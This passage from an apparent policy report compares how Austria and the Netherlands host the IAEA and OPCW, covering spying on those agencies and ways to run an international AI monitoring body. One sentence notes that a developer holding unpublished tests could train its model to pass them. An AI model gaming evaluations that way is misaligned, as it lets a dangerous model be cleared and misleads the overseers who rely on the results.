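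Maria Ivanova found that the UN Environment Programme's location in Nairobi affected its ability to recruit qualified staff and coordinate with other environmental bodies. An AI monitoring body could face the same recruitment problem even if its host never interfered.

The Geneva study is limited to one city, and its interviewees praised Geneva so readily that the researchers added questions about its drawbacks. The researchers also tried to survey the staff of several organizations but could not get the organizations to take part.

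### Access to officials and meetings

The Permanent Representation of the Netherlands to the OPCW works from inside the foreign ministry in The Hague. Its *About us* page claims a "special position as host country" but does not explain what that position brings. One likely benefit is speed, because a Dutch diplomat can hear of a problem, consult the minister's advisers and return with an answer on the same day. Austria's mission to the UN in Vienna represents the country at the IAEA, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Was ist die IAEO*. It too can call on experts from its own ministries without paying for flights.

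Distance can matter even in small procedural disputes. In June 1970 the IAEA's governors argued over whether to start discussing proposals to enlarge the Board or wait for others to arrive. Mayhew recounts that some delegations had travelled a long way for the meeting, and the governors voted 13 to 8 to go ahead. An Austrian delegation would not have had far to travel, but Austria was not on the Board that year, so it could not vote on the timing or on what the Board sent to the General Conference.

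Hosts can also pay for places where diplomats meet and learn. In 2010 Austria's foreign ministry and an American research centre set up the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, an NGO that trains diplomats, holds events and makes policy recommendations. It also published Mayhew's history. Any government could fund such a centre, but it is more useful in a city where the diplomats already live. Switzerland does the same on a larger scale in Geneva, where it funds dozens of discussion platforms. Funding these centres and platforms gives a host some influence over which subjects people discuss, though not over what they conclude.

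This access gives the host less of an advantage over large powers. The United States can staff its mission in Vienna as well as Austria staffs its own. The advantage is greatest over poor countries with few or no diplomats in the city, but those countries seldom block what Austria or the Netherlands wants.

The Dutch government has used its access openly. In April 2017, three weeks after a sarin attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, Foreign Minister Bert Koenders spoke at the OPCW's 20th anniversary. He urged member states not to question the experts' neutrality unduly and to act on their findings, including in the Security Council, and promised continued political and practical support from the Netherlands (Koenders, 2017, *Speech minister Koenders bij jubileum OPCW*). Russia and Syria kept rejecting the findings.

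Britain led the campaign for the most important change to the OPCW's powers in those years. In June 2018 members voted 82 to 24 to let the agency name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The Dutch supported the change, but Britain had a direct reason to lead, since someone had used a nerve agent in Salisbury that March.

Five years later the members reviewed the convention in The Hague and could not agree on a final document. In a memo, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that difficult relations among the members made decisions extremely hard to reach. It described a dispute with a small group that included Russia, Iran and Syria over whether to mention Syria's recent use of chemical weapons. The Dutch government knew what it wanted and the meeting was in its own country, but it could not get those governments to agree.

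A host can even be expected to answer for agency decisions it doesn't control. In 2026 the Dutch government answered parliamentary questions about Brendan Whelan, a former OPCW inspector who had objected to how the agency handled its investigation of a 2018 attack in Douma, Syria. The questions treated the result of his case against the agency as an admission of censorship and suggested that the Netherlands, as host, had a special responsibility. The government called the case an employment dispute and said there had been an open exchange of views about the final Douma report.

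### What the host's money has bought

Hosts gain no extra influence from their regular dues. The OPCW divides its costs according to the UN scale, which is based mainly on the size of each economy, so the Netherlands pays roughly what it would if the agency were in Vienna. Switzerland is among the IAEA's 20 largest contributors, though it isn't the host. If a host gains special influence through money, it must do so through voluntary contributions.

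The largest recent project at the OPCW is its Centre for Chemistry and Technology, a laboratory and training centre near The Hague. King Willem-Alexander opened it in May 2023. Donor countries covered its entire cost, about €34 million, through voluntary contributions. The Dutch contribution was the land, which the government valued at more than €2.3 million, or roughly 7 per cent of the total.

The centre develops and tests methods for inspectors. It also trains people, mainly from developing countries, who may encounter chemical weapons in their work, such as paramedics and customs officers. Most members already wanted this work done, and training for developing countries had been part of the Dutch bid. There is no sign that the Dutch used the land to push the agency towards work it would otherwise have avoided.

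Dutch influence is easier to see in the location of the OPCW's laboratory. Donations from other governments paid for the building, which is in the Netherlands, and having a specialized laboratory there gives the OPCW another reason to stay. This benefits the Dutch economy but gives the Dutch government no say in the chemists' findings.

The Netherlands has also supported the agency's work abroad. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Kamerbrief inzake beveiligingsmissie OPCW* (2025), a letter to parliament, concerned a mission to provide security for the OPCW in Syria two months after the fall of Bashar al-Assad. It began with the Netherlands' own interest in a stable Syria, for reasons of security and migration. Inspectors may be unable to reach a site without protection, so an agency that depended on one country for it could become reluctant to offend that country. But other governments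 with capable armed forces could offer the same protection without hosting the agency.

Austria's gifts have followed its own priorities too. In June 2023 it gave the IAEA €1 million for nuclear safety in Ukraine, Vindobona reported. An Austrian government that dislikes nuclear power could support this work without helping to build reactors. The gift may have allowed the agency to do more safety work, but it was under 0.3 per cent of what the IAEA spent in Austria that year and could hardly change the agency's overall direction.

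### Austria against nuclear power

Promoting nuclear power is one of the IAEA's main purposes, but Austria has opposed it for nearly half a century. On 5 November 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5 to 49.5 per cent not to start up the country's first nuclear power station, which had already been built at Zwentendorf on the Danube. Parliament then banned nuclear power by law. In 1999 it put the ban into the constitution, according to the University of Vienna's *Austria and the IAEA*. Austrians have since protested against reactors in neighbouring countries, above all Temelín in the Czech Republic. Their government also went to court to stop the EU from classifying some nuclear investment as sustainable, but it lost in 2025.

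Austria has not persuaded the IAEA's other members to drop the agency's work promoting nuclear power. Under its Statute, the agency must still seek to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, including through electric power. It helps countries plan their first reactors, and in March 2024 it held a summit in Brussels with the Belgian government to promote nuclear energy.

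Austria's failure to change the IAEA's Statute is strong evidence that a host cannot set an agency's agenda. Austrian opposition to nuclear power is popular at home, written into the constitution and decades old, so weak motivation cannot explain the failure. But a change to the Statute needs the support of two-thirds of the voting members and then acceptance by two-thirds of all members, many of which want nuclear power or help with nuclear technology. Austria would have needed extraordinary influence to overcome that, so its failure does not rule out smaller successes.

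Such successes are most likely in nuclear safety, because Austria wants stricter standards for reactors near its borders. Its record on nuclear safety looks much like that of other small European countries. Austria signed the IAEA's two conventions on nuclear accidents on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, as did Switzerland and Denmark. Austria has not joined the Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage, the IAEA's main treaty on who pays after an accident.

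The agency has had little power over Austrian opinion in return. In 1970 the public broadcaster ORF showed a satirical programme that portrayed the IAEA as a host of cocktail parties and needless conferences. Sigvard Eklund, the director-general, tried to stop a repeat and failed. He wrote to Foreign Minister Kurt Waldheim that he was "shocked" the Austrian authorities had allowed the attack. In 1978 Austrians rejected nuclear power, even though the agency promoted it and employed many people in Vienna.

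### The removal of José Bustani

At the OPCW, the clearest case of political pressure on the leadership came from the United States. José Bustani, the Brazilian who had led the agency since it opened, was reappointed unopposed in 2000 for a term due to run until 2005. In early 2002 the United States began a campaign to remove him. American officials accused him of mismanaging the agency's money and staff and of exceeding his role. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention. If Iraq had joined, his inspectors would have gone there while the Bush administration was making its case against Saddam Hussein.

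The Convention has a procedure for appointing a director-general but none for dismissing one. In March, the United States first asked the Executive Council for a vote of no confidence. The motion needed 28 votes, two-thirds of the Council's members, but got only 17, with five against and 18 abstentions. The United States then called for a special session of all the member states in The Hague, where abstentions would not count.

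On 22 April the members removed Bustani by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions. Russia, China and Brazil were among those against. The 48 were only about a third of the agency's 145 members, but well over the required two-thirds of those voting. The United States paid more than a fifth of the OPCW's budget, so governments had reason to fear for the agency's finances if the dispute continued.

Bustani took his case to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. In July 2003 the tribunal ruled his dismissal unlawful and set it aside. It reasoned that international officials could not be independent if member states could dismiss them at will. It ordered the OPCW to compensate him for lost pay and pay €50,000 in moral damages. Bustani had not asked for his job back, and his successor, Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina,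 stayed in office.

The Dutch government does not seem to have led either side, and the best-known accounts say little about its role. Its one vote could not have changed a result of 48 to seven, and the headquarters agreement gave the government no right to block a dismissal.

Still, the affair is weaker evidence against host influence than it may appear. It would be strong evidence if the Netherlands had fought to keep Bustani and lost. If the Dutch wanted him gone, or did not much care, the affair did not test the host's influence. It shows that a large contributor with many allies can remove an agency's head without hosting the agency, even when the Council has refused to act.

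A seat in a small country would not protect the leader of an AI monitoring body from the United States or China. A rule requiring specific grounds and a hearing before any dismissal vote might help more. Bustani won his legal case 15 months after his dismissal, too late to affect who ran the OPCW.

### Separating the seat from the effort

Hosts are often active and respected members, probably in part because governments that compete for an agency usually care about its subject already. The Netherlands had worked for years on the chemical weapons ban before it won the OPCW. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2018), a letter on its aims for that year's review conference, describes the Convention as a fundamental part of the world's non-proliferation system. A country with those views would probably have sent good diplomats and given money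 even if the agency had gone to Geneva.

Austria's own explanation of its standing has little to do with hosting. In a text on the UN Vienna website, Austria attributes its high profile to its "active, fair, and principled engagement". As evidence, it cites three terms on the Security Council, which meets in New York, and two on the Human Rights Council, which meets in Geneva and which Austria presided over in 2020. Austria may have made useful contacts in Vienna, but it had to win those posts in votes by other governments that were not about hosting.

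The fairest test would compare countries that won an agency with similar countries that wanted it and lost. A rough version based on years served on the IAEA's Board puts Austria behind Switzerland and Denmark. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for informal influence, such as how often a government's proposals end up in the agency's decisions. This would be hard because diplomats settle many of these questions in private, and a successful government may let another country take the credit.

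Some of the benefits depend on location. A government can put its mission to the OPCW inside its own foreign ministry only if the ministry and the agency are in the same city, and local hiring follows the headquarters. But the evidence on access mostly shows an opportunity for influence rather than influence itself. Dairon and Badache found that being close together did not automatically lead organizations in Geneva to cooperate. One Swiss diplomat told them that many had been in the city for a long time without talking to each other much. Swiss officials had to pay for programmes and bring people together, and a host that wants to influence an agency would have to work at it too.

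The case that hosts gain formal control is much weaker. Austria and the Netherlands have no reserved votes, and neither has been able to impose its main policy on an agency whose members were divided or opposed. Both are small countries, though, so this may not apply to a host as powerful as the United States or China.

A small country that loses the contest for a headquarters can still have influence by posting more diplomats to the winning city, lending the agency experts and paying for work it considers important. Switzerland lost the contest for the IAEA's headquarters in 1956 and has since spent seven more years on the agency's Board than Austria.

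## Spying at the seat

A host country's police and intelligence services know the streets, hotels and telephone networks around an agency's headquarters, so they are as well placed to steal the agency's secrets as to protect them. An inspection agency holds many secrets worth stealing, such as the evidence against a suspected government or the trade secrets of the companies it visits.

There seems to be no public evidence that the Dutch have spied on the OPCW or the Austrians on the IAEA. In the known cases, the spies worked for other member states.

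### The operation outside the OPCW

On 10 April 2018, four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, flew from Moscow to Amsterdam on diplomatic passports. An employee of the Russian embassy met them at the airport. The fullest account is the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague*. It contains the speeches that the minister, Ank Bijleveld, and the head of Dutch military intelligence, General Onno Eichelsheim, gave six months later.

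Eichelsheim's service noticed the four men on 11 April during its routine watch on foreign spies. With help from a partner service, it worked out that they were preparing to break into a computer network from close by, and by the next day it knew the target was the OPCW. On the afternoon of 13 April the men had a rented car in a hotel car park next to the headquarters, with their equipment running in the boot. The Dutch intervened at a quarter to five and escorted all four out of the country that day. The men's diplomatic passports probably explain why the Dutch expelled them instead of putting them on trial.

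The officers left behind a receipt for a taxi that one of them had taken to the Moscow airport from a street behind a GRU barracks. They had bought train tickets to Switzerland for 17 April, and one of their laptops had been used to search for a laboratory in Spiez that analyses samples for the OPCW. Dutch counter-intelligence could guard the OPCW's headquarters but not a laboratory in another country.

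According to The Moscow Times' *Dutch authorities say they disrupted Russian attempt to hack chemical weapons watchdog*, the OPCW was then working on two cases that mattered to the Russian government. One was the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, for which Britain blamed Russia. The other was the attack in Douma, for which Western governments blamed Russia's ally Syria. The OPCW had sent out its Salisbury findings on 12 April, so a break-in the next day could not have revealed them early. The motive is easy to guess but unproven. Eichelsheim said it was "impossible to be sure" from the technical evidence, according to Computer Weekly's *Detail of Dutch reaction to Russian cyber attack made public deliberately* (2018).

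The Dutch government said nothing publicly until 4 October. American prosecutors had asked for Dutch help in August and were about to announce charges against Russian intelligence officers, which would have made the details public anyway. Bijleveld said she chose that day for this reason, though she also wanted to warn the GRU and make its operations harder. A spokeswoman for the Russian foreign ministry dismissed the accusations as "big fantasies", according to Dutch News' *Russian attempt to hack chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague thwarted* (2018). Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov later called the visit a routine trip, which is hard to reconcile with the equipment in the car.

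Dutch officials briefed the OPCW's director-general about the operation on 4 October, the day the public learned of it, according to an OPCW statement (2018). They may have told the agency something earlier, since it had a different director-general in April. But a host's intelligence service can know more about an attack on an agency than the agency does, so the headquarters agreement for an AI monitoring body should require the host to warn the body of such attacks at once.

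### What Dutch alliances added

The Netherlands needed both its own capable services and allies willing to share what they knew. Those alliances also made it a party to the dispute with Russia. British representatives took part in the press conference, and the Dutch and British prime ministers issued a joint statement condemning the GRU. The Oman Observer's *Dutch ‘thwart’ Russian cyber attack on OPCW* reported that NATO's secretary-general told Russia to stop its "reckless" behaviour. In a letter to parliament, the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Disruption of a GRU cyber operation in The Hague* (2018), Bijleveld invoked the host's "particular responsibility" to keep international organizations free and safe, and promised to raise the GRU's conduct in the EU and NATO.

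Britain had accused Russia in the Salisbury case, which the OPCW had just examined, so to Moscow the agency's host now appeared to be openly siding with one party to the dispute. The Dutch still had good reasons to go public. Exposing the four officers made it harder for them to work elsewhere, and the evidence was specific enough that a fair-minded government could judge it without trusting NATO.

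An AI body in a NATO country could run into the same problem with China. If the host used American help to catch Chinese intelligence officers, China could dismiss the case as an American story. Vienna's experience also gives some reason to worry that a host that depends on American intelligence might look less hard for American spies.

### Who listened to the IAEA

In December 2004, the Washington Post reported that the Bush administration had dozens of intercepted calls between Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director-general, and Iranian diplomats (Linzer, *IAEA Leader's Phone Tapped*, 2004). Three unnamed American officials told Linzer about the intercepts and said the administration was searching the transcripts for material to help remove him. ElBaradei had questioned American intelligence on Iraq and was taking a cautious line on Iran. Those who had read the transcripts said they contained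 no evidence of wrongdoing, though some colleagues thought he sounded too soft on the Iranians.

The CIA refused to comment, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, said it had no information to provide. An IAEA spokesman said the agency had "always assumed" that such things went on. The campaign against ElBaradei failed because the administration could not find a rival candidate. The Arms Control Association's *ElBaradei Unopposed for Third Term* reports that the administration needed a little over a third of the Board to block him, but he stood unopposed for a third term.

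Three officials with knowledge of the transcripts make the report credible, but nobody has published the transcripts, and the American government has not admitted to having them. ElBaradei treated the wiretapping as fact in an interview published in English as Salon's *The world has ignored our warnings* (2009). He said it had not bothered him much but had deeply disturbed his daughter. He may have known only what the newspapers had reported. There seems to be no similar evidence for any other IAEA director-general. It is unclear where the Americans picked up the calls, so the Austrian authorities may never have had a chance to stop the interception.

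The evidence against Germany is more direct. In June 2018 two Austrian publications, *Der Standard* and *Profil*, reported that the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, had spied on about 2,000 targets in Austria between 1999 and 2006. Their reports relied on BND files from a German source. The targets included the IAEA, OPEC, the American and Iranian embassies and several Austrian ministries, according to Swissinfo's *Germany alleged to have spied on Swiss firms in Austria*. A target list does not show what the BND actually heard. Reuters' *Austria calls on Germany to clarify spying allegations* (2018) reported that Chancellor Sebastian Kurz asked Germany for an explanation and said there must be "no such thing among friendly states".

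Austria does not seem to have expelled anyone over either report. The comparison with the Netherlands is a little unfair, because the Dutch caught four men at work while the Austrians read about the BND in the press 12 years later. But neither host has publicly caught a friendly service spying on its inspection agency. The Dutch operation is good evidence that a host will defend an agency against a rival, but much weaker evidence that it will do so against an ally.

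### The gap in Austrian law

Austrian prosecutors would have struggled with either case even if they had found a suspect. As it stood in July 2025, section 256 of the criminal code punishes anyone who runs or supports a secret intelligence service "to the detriment of the Republic of Austria" with six months to five years in prison (JUSLINE, *§ 256 StGB Geheimer Nachrichtendienst zum Nachteil Österreichs*, 2025). This law covered spying on an Austrian ministry, but usually not spying only on the IAEA. Newsday reported in April 2024 that another offence, which covers work for foreign military intelligence, carries a maximum of two years. Alma Zadić, then justice minister, said the gaps had let foreign services "spy with impunity in Austria".

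Her government promised a reform after the investigation of Egisto Ott, a former officer of Austria's domestic intelligence service whom prosecutors accused of passing information to Russia. The coalition parties could not agree on one. They settled for a decree directing prosecutors to pursue spying even when it did not directly harm Austria, according to Kurier's *Justizministerium plant strengere Regeln gegen Spionage*. The decree was a weak substitute for reform because a decree cannot create a new crime.

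The present government's justice ministry drafted a new law in March 2026, and the cabinet agreed on a reform on 11 November. Spying for a secret service against an EU body, or against an international organization with its seat in Austria, would carry up to five years in prison. The maximum for spying on Austria would double to ten years, according to the Austrian magazine Trend's *Spionagegesetz*. Recruiting agents or letting oneself be recruited would become a crime. Heute's *Kommt ganz sicher nicht* noted that the reform still had to pass the legislature.

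Foreign Minister Meinl-Reisinger presented the reform as a defence of Vienna's reputation as a seat. It came two weeks after Austria offered to host the AI centre, but was drafted months before the offer. Critics complained the next day that the government had still not published a bill. Martin Kreutner, an Austrian anti-corruption expert, warned of diplomatic "minefields", because the government was aiming at Russia although almost every embassy now has antennas on its roof. Heute's *Unredlich* also quoted a prosecutors' representative who said her colleagues needed more staff to handle the extra work. The justice minister, Anna Sporrer, thought a single-digit percentage of existing judges and prosecutors would be enough.

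The difficulty Kreutner identifies is that enforcing the law evenly would require Austria to pursue people spying for Germany or the United States as well as for Russia. Otherwise, the governments it singled out would have a fair complaint about their host.

Austria cannot use the law to prosecute diplomats either, because they have immunity. In April 2026 it asked Russia to lift the immunity of embassy staff it suspected of spying with rooftop antennas. Russia refused, and Austria expelled them, bringing the total expelled since the invasion of Ukraine to 14, according to Vindobona's *A Blow to "Antennenwald"*. The reform should help more against people without immunity, such as a cleaner or computer contractor paid by a foreign intelligence service.

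Austria can also keep suspected spies out. The government says it has refused visas in 63 cases since it took office in 2025. This may protect the agencies in Vienna, but members fear that a host could use the same power to turn away delegates. The figure does not show whether any of the 63 cases involved someone headed for a mission at the IAEA or the UN.

### When the host does the listening

The best-known case of a host spying on an international organization comes from New York. Three weeks before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the British newspaper the *Observer* published a secret NSA directive ordering more eavesdropping on UN diplomats. The United States was then asking the Security Council to support the war, so it had a strong motive to spy as well as the access.

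Austria and the Netherlands have usually had less at stake in their agencies' decisions, but it is still hard to check whether they spy on them. Dutch intelligence had to watch the area around the OPCW closely to find the four Russians, and the OPCW cannot know what else the Dutch picked up. Austria's written promise not to intercept the IAEA's communications is of limited use because the IAEA could rarely tell if Austria broke it.

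A host country's security service can also leak information. If the accusations against Ott are true, a foreign government was getting information from inside the service that was supposed to help protect the international agencies in Vienna.

### The agency's own defences

Attacks on the OPCW continued after 2018. In March 2026 Director-General Fernando Arias told the Executive Council that the Secretariat had blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails since the previous session in October, most of them ordinary spam and fraud. His staff had also stopped a more serious threat, an advanced malware campaign of a kind that could have taken over the agency's systems or exposed confidential information. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) names no culprit and reports no successful break-in.

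The agency's own staff did this work. A host can pass on warnings, but its officials need permission to enter the building, so they cannot run the computers inside. The EU gave the OPCW €2.1 million under a decision to support its cyber security (OPCW, 2021).

The host's contribution is limited even for the security of the building itself. On 3 December 2021 a violent group broke into the OPCW's main building. The agency has since installed new garage doors and tighter access controls. The remaining work, on the guard house, gates, fence and intrusion detection, costs €6 million, of which the Netherlands has pledged €1 million. Most of the rest comes from the agency's own surpluses. Construction is due to start at the end of 2026.

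Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have to disclose enough to show that they are complying with it, and the OPCW has to protect what they disclose, as its deputy director-general explained in *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025). The Convention's annex on confidential information requires the Secretariat to classify information by sensitivity and give staff access only to what they need for their work. Staff sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave. Inspectors must be no more intrusive than their task requires. The IAEA's Statute likewise forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets.

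If someone breaks these rules, the OPCW's director-general can discipline them and, in serious cases, lift their immunity so that a court can try them. A 20-member commission handles disputes between a state and the OPCW over a breach. But under the annex, the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff, so a company that lost a valuable formula could not expect it to pay for the loss.

Some information has to leave the headquarters. The OPCW (2026) plans to send members its report on verification in 2025 through SIX, its electronic system for official communications with them. SIX can protect the report in transit, but after that the report's secrecy depends on the governments that receive it.

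### What an AI body would have to protect

An AI body would hold different secrets but face the same threats. Its host could help a lot with some of those threats but very little with others.

| What the body might hold | What the host can do | What the body must do itself |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results and unpublished tests | Guard the offices and catch intruders nearby | Limit who can open the files |
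| Incident reports | Little, once other governments have copies | Send them securely and leave out details that members do not need |
| Logins to models that stay with their developers | Very little against an attacker abroad | Secure the accounts and watch for unusual use |
| Copies of models | Guard the building and prosecute people who bribe staff | Keep the machines off outside networks and control all copying |

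Unpublished tests need protection even from the companies under review. A developer that obtained the questions could train its model to pass them, and the body might then unknowingly clear a dangerous model.

Incident reports are harder to keep secret because they are useful only if the body shares them. A report might describe a weakness that other developers have not yet fixed. A company that expects its report to reach rivals or foreign intelligence services will write as little as the rules allow, however well the host guards the building. The body could send members a short warning first and the full details only after developers have fixed the problem.

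The most valuable thing a spy could steal from an AI agency would be a copy of a frontier model. The thief would have the finished product, while an inspector who steals papers from a chemical plant gets only part of what a competitor needs to copy one. An agency holding such models would attract the world's best intelligence services, so it would need a host at least as capable of countering them as the Netherlands was in 2018.

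Good counter-intelligence outside the building would not stop a staff member from copying a model inside it. Some staff might be under pressure from their own governments. The host could offer to vet them, but that would give it a say in hiring, and other members would be right to object. The body would have to vet staff itself and arrange the work so that nobody could copy a model alone.

Evaluators could avoid part of this risk by testing models through a remote login while the developer kept the files. An attacker could then target the evaluators' accounts from anywhere, and the host's police could do little to help. But the body would have no copies of the models to steal, and the strength of a city's counter-intelligence would matter less in choosing the seat.

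## Whether the technical work must be done at the seat

If evaluators can test a model from anywhere, the AI monitoring body's seat may not matter much. Inspection agencies already do most of their checking far from headquarters. The IAEA reported that its staff carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in 2024 at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. Few of these can have been in Austria, which has no working nuclear power station.

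### The IAEA's laboratories and regional offices

The IAEA does much of its laboratory work at Seibersdorf, about 35 kilometres from Vienna. The site opened in 1962, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA completes modernisation of its laboratories*. It has eight laboratories for subjects such as farming and health, and two for safeguards, the agency's term for its checks on nuclear material. One of the safeguards laboratories measures uranium and plutonium samples to check a state's accounts. The other tests environmental samples, such as dust inspectors wiped off a wall, for tiny traces that can reveal work the state never declared.

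Seibersdorf was too small to analyse every sample itself. *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand*, an older paper, put its capacity at no more than a fifth of the environmental samples, so laboratories in member states analysed the rest. By mid-2025 the network had 26 laboratories, run by the European Commission or located in 13 countries, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The countries include the United States, Russia and China. Using laboratories in different countries also makes the results easier to defend, because a government that distrusts American chemists has less reason to reject a finding that a Chinese or Brazilian laboratory has also reached.

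Some samples are analysed near where inspectors collect them. The IAEA and Japan jointly run a laboratory at Rokkasho, where Japan has built a plant to recover plutonium from used fuel. Inspectors can also measure uranium enrichment on site, without shipping samples.

The agency has regional offices in Geneva, New York, Toronto and Tokyo, according to *International Atomic Energy Agency*, a profile by NTI, an American research group. Only the Toronto and Tokyo offices support inspections. Canada and Japan both have large nuclear industries, and many Canadian reactors refuel while running, so there is always material to track. The Tokyo office opened in 1984. It stores and repairs equipment, supplies analysts to Rokkasho and helps inspectors respond at short notice, according to the IAEA. The two offices were especially useful when the pandemic stopped most travel. They carried out 71 inspections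 between March and May 2020, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*, while the agency had to charter aircraft to reach some other countries.

The IAEA takes measurements in many places, but it brings the evidence together and evaluates it mainly in Vienna. Cameras and sensors in many plants send data straight to headquarters, which helped the agency keep track of nuclear material in Ukraine when the war kept inspectors away. Specialists then compare each state's declarations with inspection results, satellite images and trade records.

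### How the OPCW uses other countries' laboratories

The OPCW depends on national laboratories even more. Its own laboratory, in the centre that opened near The Hague in 2023, prepares the inspectors' equipment and runs the regular tests that national laboratories must pass to become and remain "designated". More than 20 have that status. When a sample needs analysis away from the site, the OPCW's chemists divide it and send portions to at least two designated laboratories. If only one country did the analysis, an accused government could easily object to the choice of country. But every laboratory needs protection, as the Russian officers' interest in Spiez showed.

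The OPCW has no equivalent of the IAEA's Toronto and Tokyo offices. Its inspectors travelled from the Netherlands to make 241 visits to industrial sites in 2019. Chemical plants are scattered across dozens of countries and most are rarely inspected, so a permanent office near them would be idle much of the time. An office is worth having where inspectors return often to the same few places, and frontier AI developers fit that description better than chemical plants do.

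### A weather centre in three countries

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which does not carry out inspections, shows that an international organization can keep its most expensive equipment outside the country where it has its headquarters. The Centre is based in Reading, in England. By the mid-2010s it needed a bigger data centre than the one it had there, and in 2017 its member states chose Bologna, in Italy, for the new one. The forecasts moved to the supercomputer in Bologna in 2022, and scientists in Reading use it over a network.

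The centre's third site, in Bonn, has more to do with politics. Britain's departure from the EU made Reading an awkward base for the climate and air-quality services that the centre runs with EU money, so the centre opened the Bonn office for that work. Britain lost some of the jobs even though it had not mistreated the organization, but the headquarters stayed in Reading.

### Why a host cannot open the inspected state's doors

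An inspection agency also needs permission from the state it inspects, which its host cannot supply. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director-general, said at the opening of its General Conference in Vienna on 14 September 2026 that the agency had done no field verification in Iran for more than six months, apart from one inspection of the Bushehr nuclear power plant in June, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA's Grossi urges diplomacy, inspections with Iran* (2026). A second Bushehr inspection lasted from 12 to 15 September, according to Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

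Bushehr is also the least worrying site, because it runs on low-enriched Russian uranium. The inspectors are mainly concerned with roughly 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade. They should check such material every month, according to ETV Bharat's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Says It's Been Unable To Inspect Iranian Facilities* (2026), but have been unable to verify it since Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

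Inspectors lost access to Iran's nuclear sites in stages. After the 2025 war, Iran kept them out of the bombed sites but let them into every undamaged facility at least once, except a power station still under construction, according to *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (Los Angeles Times, 27 February 2026). The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and Grossi later said the agency had to withdraw its inspectors. In November Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme.

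Austria could do nothing about any of these grievances. It could not even get Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, to the conference. It asked for an exemption from the UN travel ban on him, but the UN sanctions committee refused after the United States objected, Shafaq News reported. A host can make its own exceptions to EU travel bans, but only the committee could grant one to this UN ban.

Without access, the IAEA has had to rely on commercial satellite images. These showed vehicles coming and going at a tunnel entrance in Isfahan, where Iran stored enriched uranium, but not what was inside. An AI body that lost access could similarly test models already on the market and estimate the size of data centres from above, but it would know little about the models that companies were still training or using only internally. If the US or Chinese government told its developers to stop cooperating,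 a good host in Vienna or Geneva could not make them resume.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, many of them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Beijing or Hangzhou, so an AI body could cover much of the industry with a few small offices. The simplest arrangement would be to put evaluators inside the companies.

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for others, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. Both promises are voluntary and concern third-party evaluators, not officials of an international body. No Chinese developer appears to have made a similar promise.

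An embedded evaluator could test a model before its release, see how the company uses it internally and question the engineers who built it, all without the model files leaving the building. Inspectors have worked like this before. OPCW teams stayed at chemical weapons destruction plants while the plants operated, and the American nuclear regulator keeps resident inspectors at power stations. Resident inspectors may come to see things as the company does, so the American regulator limits how long they can stay at one plant.

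For this design, the seat needs staff who can appoint the evaluators, move them between companies, compare their findings and support them in a dispute. It needs a little secure storage but no laboratory. The harder agreements would be with the American and Chinese governments, which would have to grant visas and some immunity to foreigners working inside their most valuable companies. Both agreements would be needed even if Austria or Switzerland offered a generous headquarters agreement.

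### A central testing facility

The body could instead run models on its own computers. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, contains the closest well-known proposal, an "AI Safety Project" that would give safety researchers large computing resources and access to advanced models. A testing facility would need much the same things. Austria's proposed centre could grow in this direction, though the government has not proposed a large computing site.

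Central testing would let the staff examine every model under the same conditions, without a company watching which questions they asked. It would be easiest for models whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), as several leading Chinese companies do, because anyone with enough hardware can run them. But once the weights are public, a warning may come too late to be of much use.

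Testing an unpublished model this way means persuading the developer to hand over a copy, despite the risk of theft and any export controls. Remote access would avoid the transfer, but the developer could see at least some of the tests and would control the connection.

Even here, the computers don't need to be at the seat. Like the weather centre, the body could keep its leadership in one country and its computers in another, where electricity and suitable buildings were easier to find. That country would have to guard them. Only the people who approve the tests and interpret the results have a strong reason to be at headquarters.

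### A network of national institutes

Under the third design, each country's institute would test the companies on its territory, and a small secretariat would coordinate the institutes. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues made a related proposal, in which an international organization would certify that countries regulate AI properly and leave the countries to deal with the companies. They drew on the international agencies for aviation and shipping, which set standards that national authorities enforce.

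Part of such a network already exists. Its founding members in 2024 were the EU and nine countries, among them the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya. Their institutes have run joint tests to find out why their results for the same model differ. China was not a founding member, so the network has no institute with legal power over Chinese developers.

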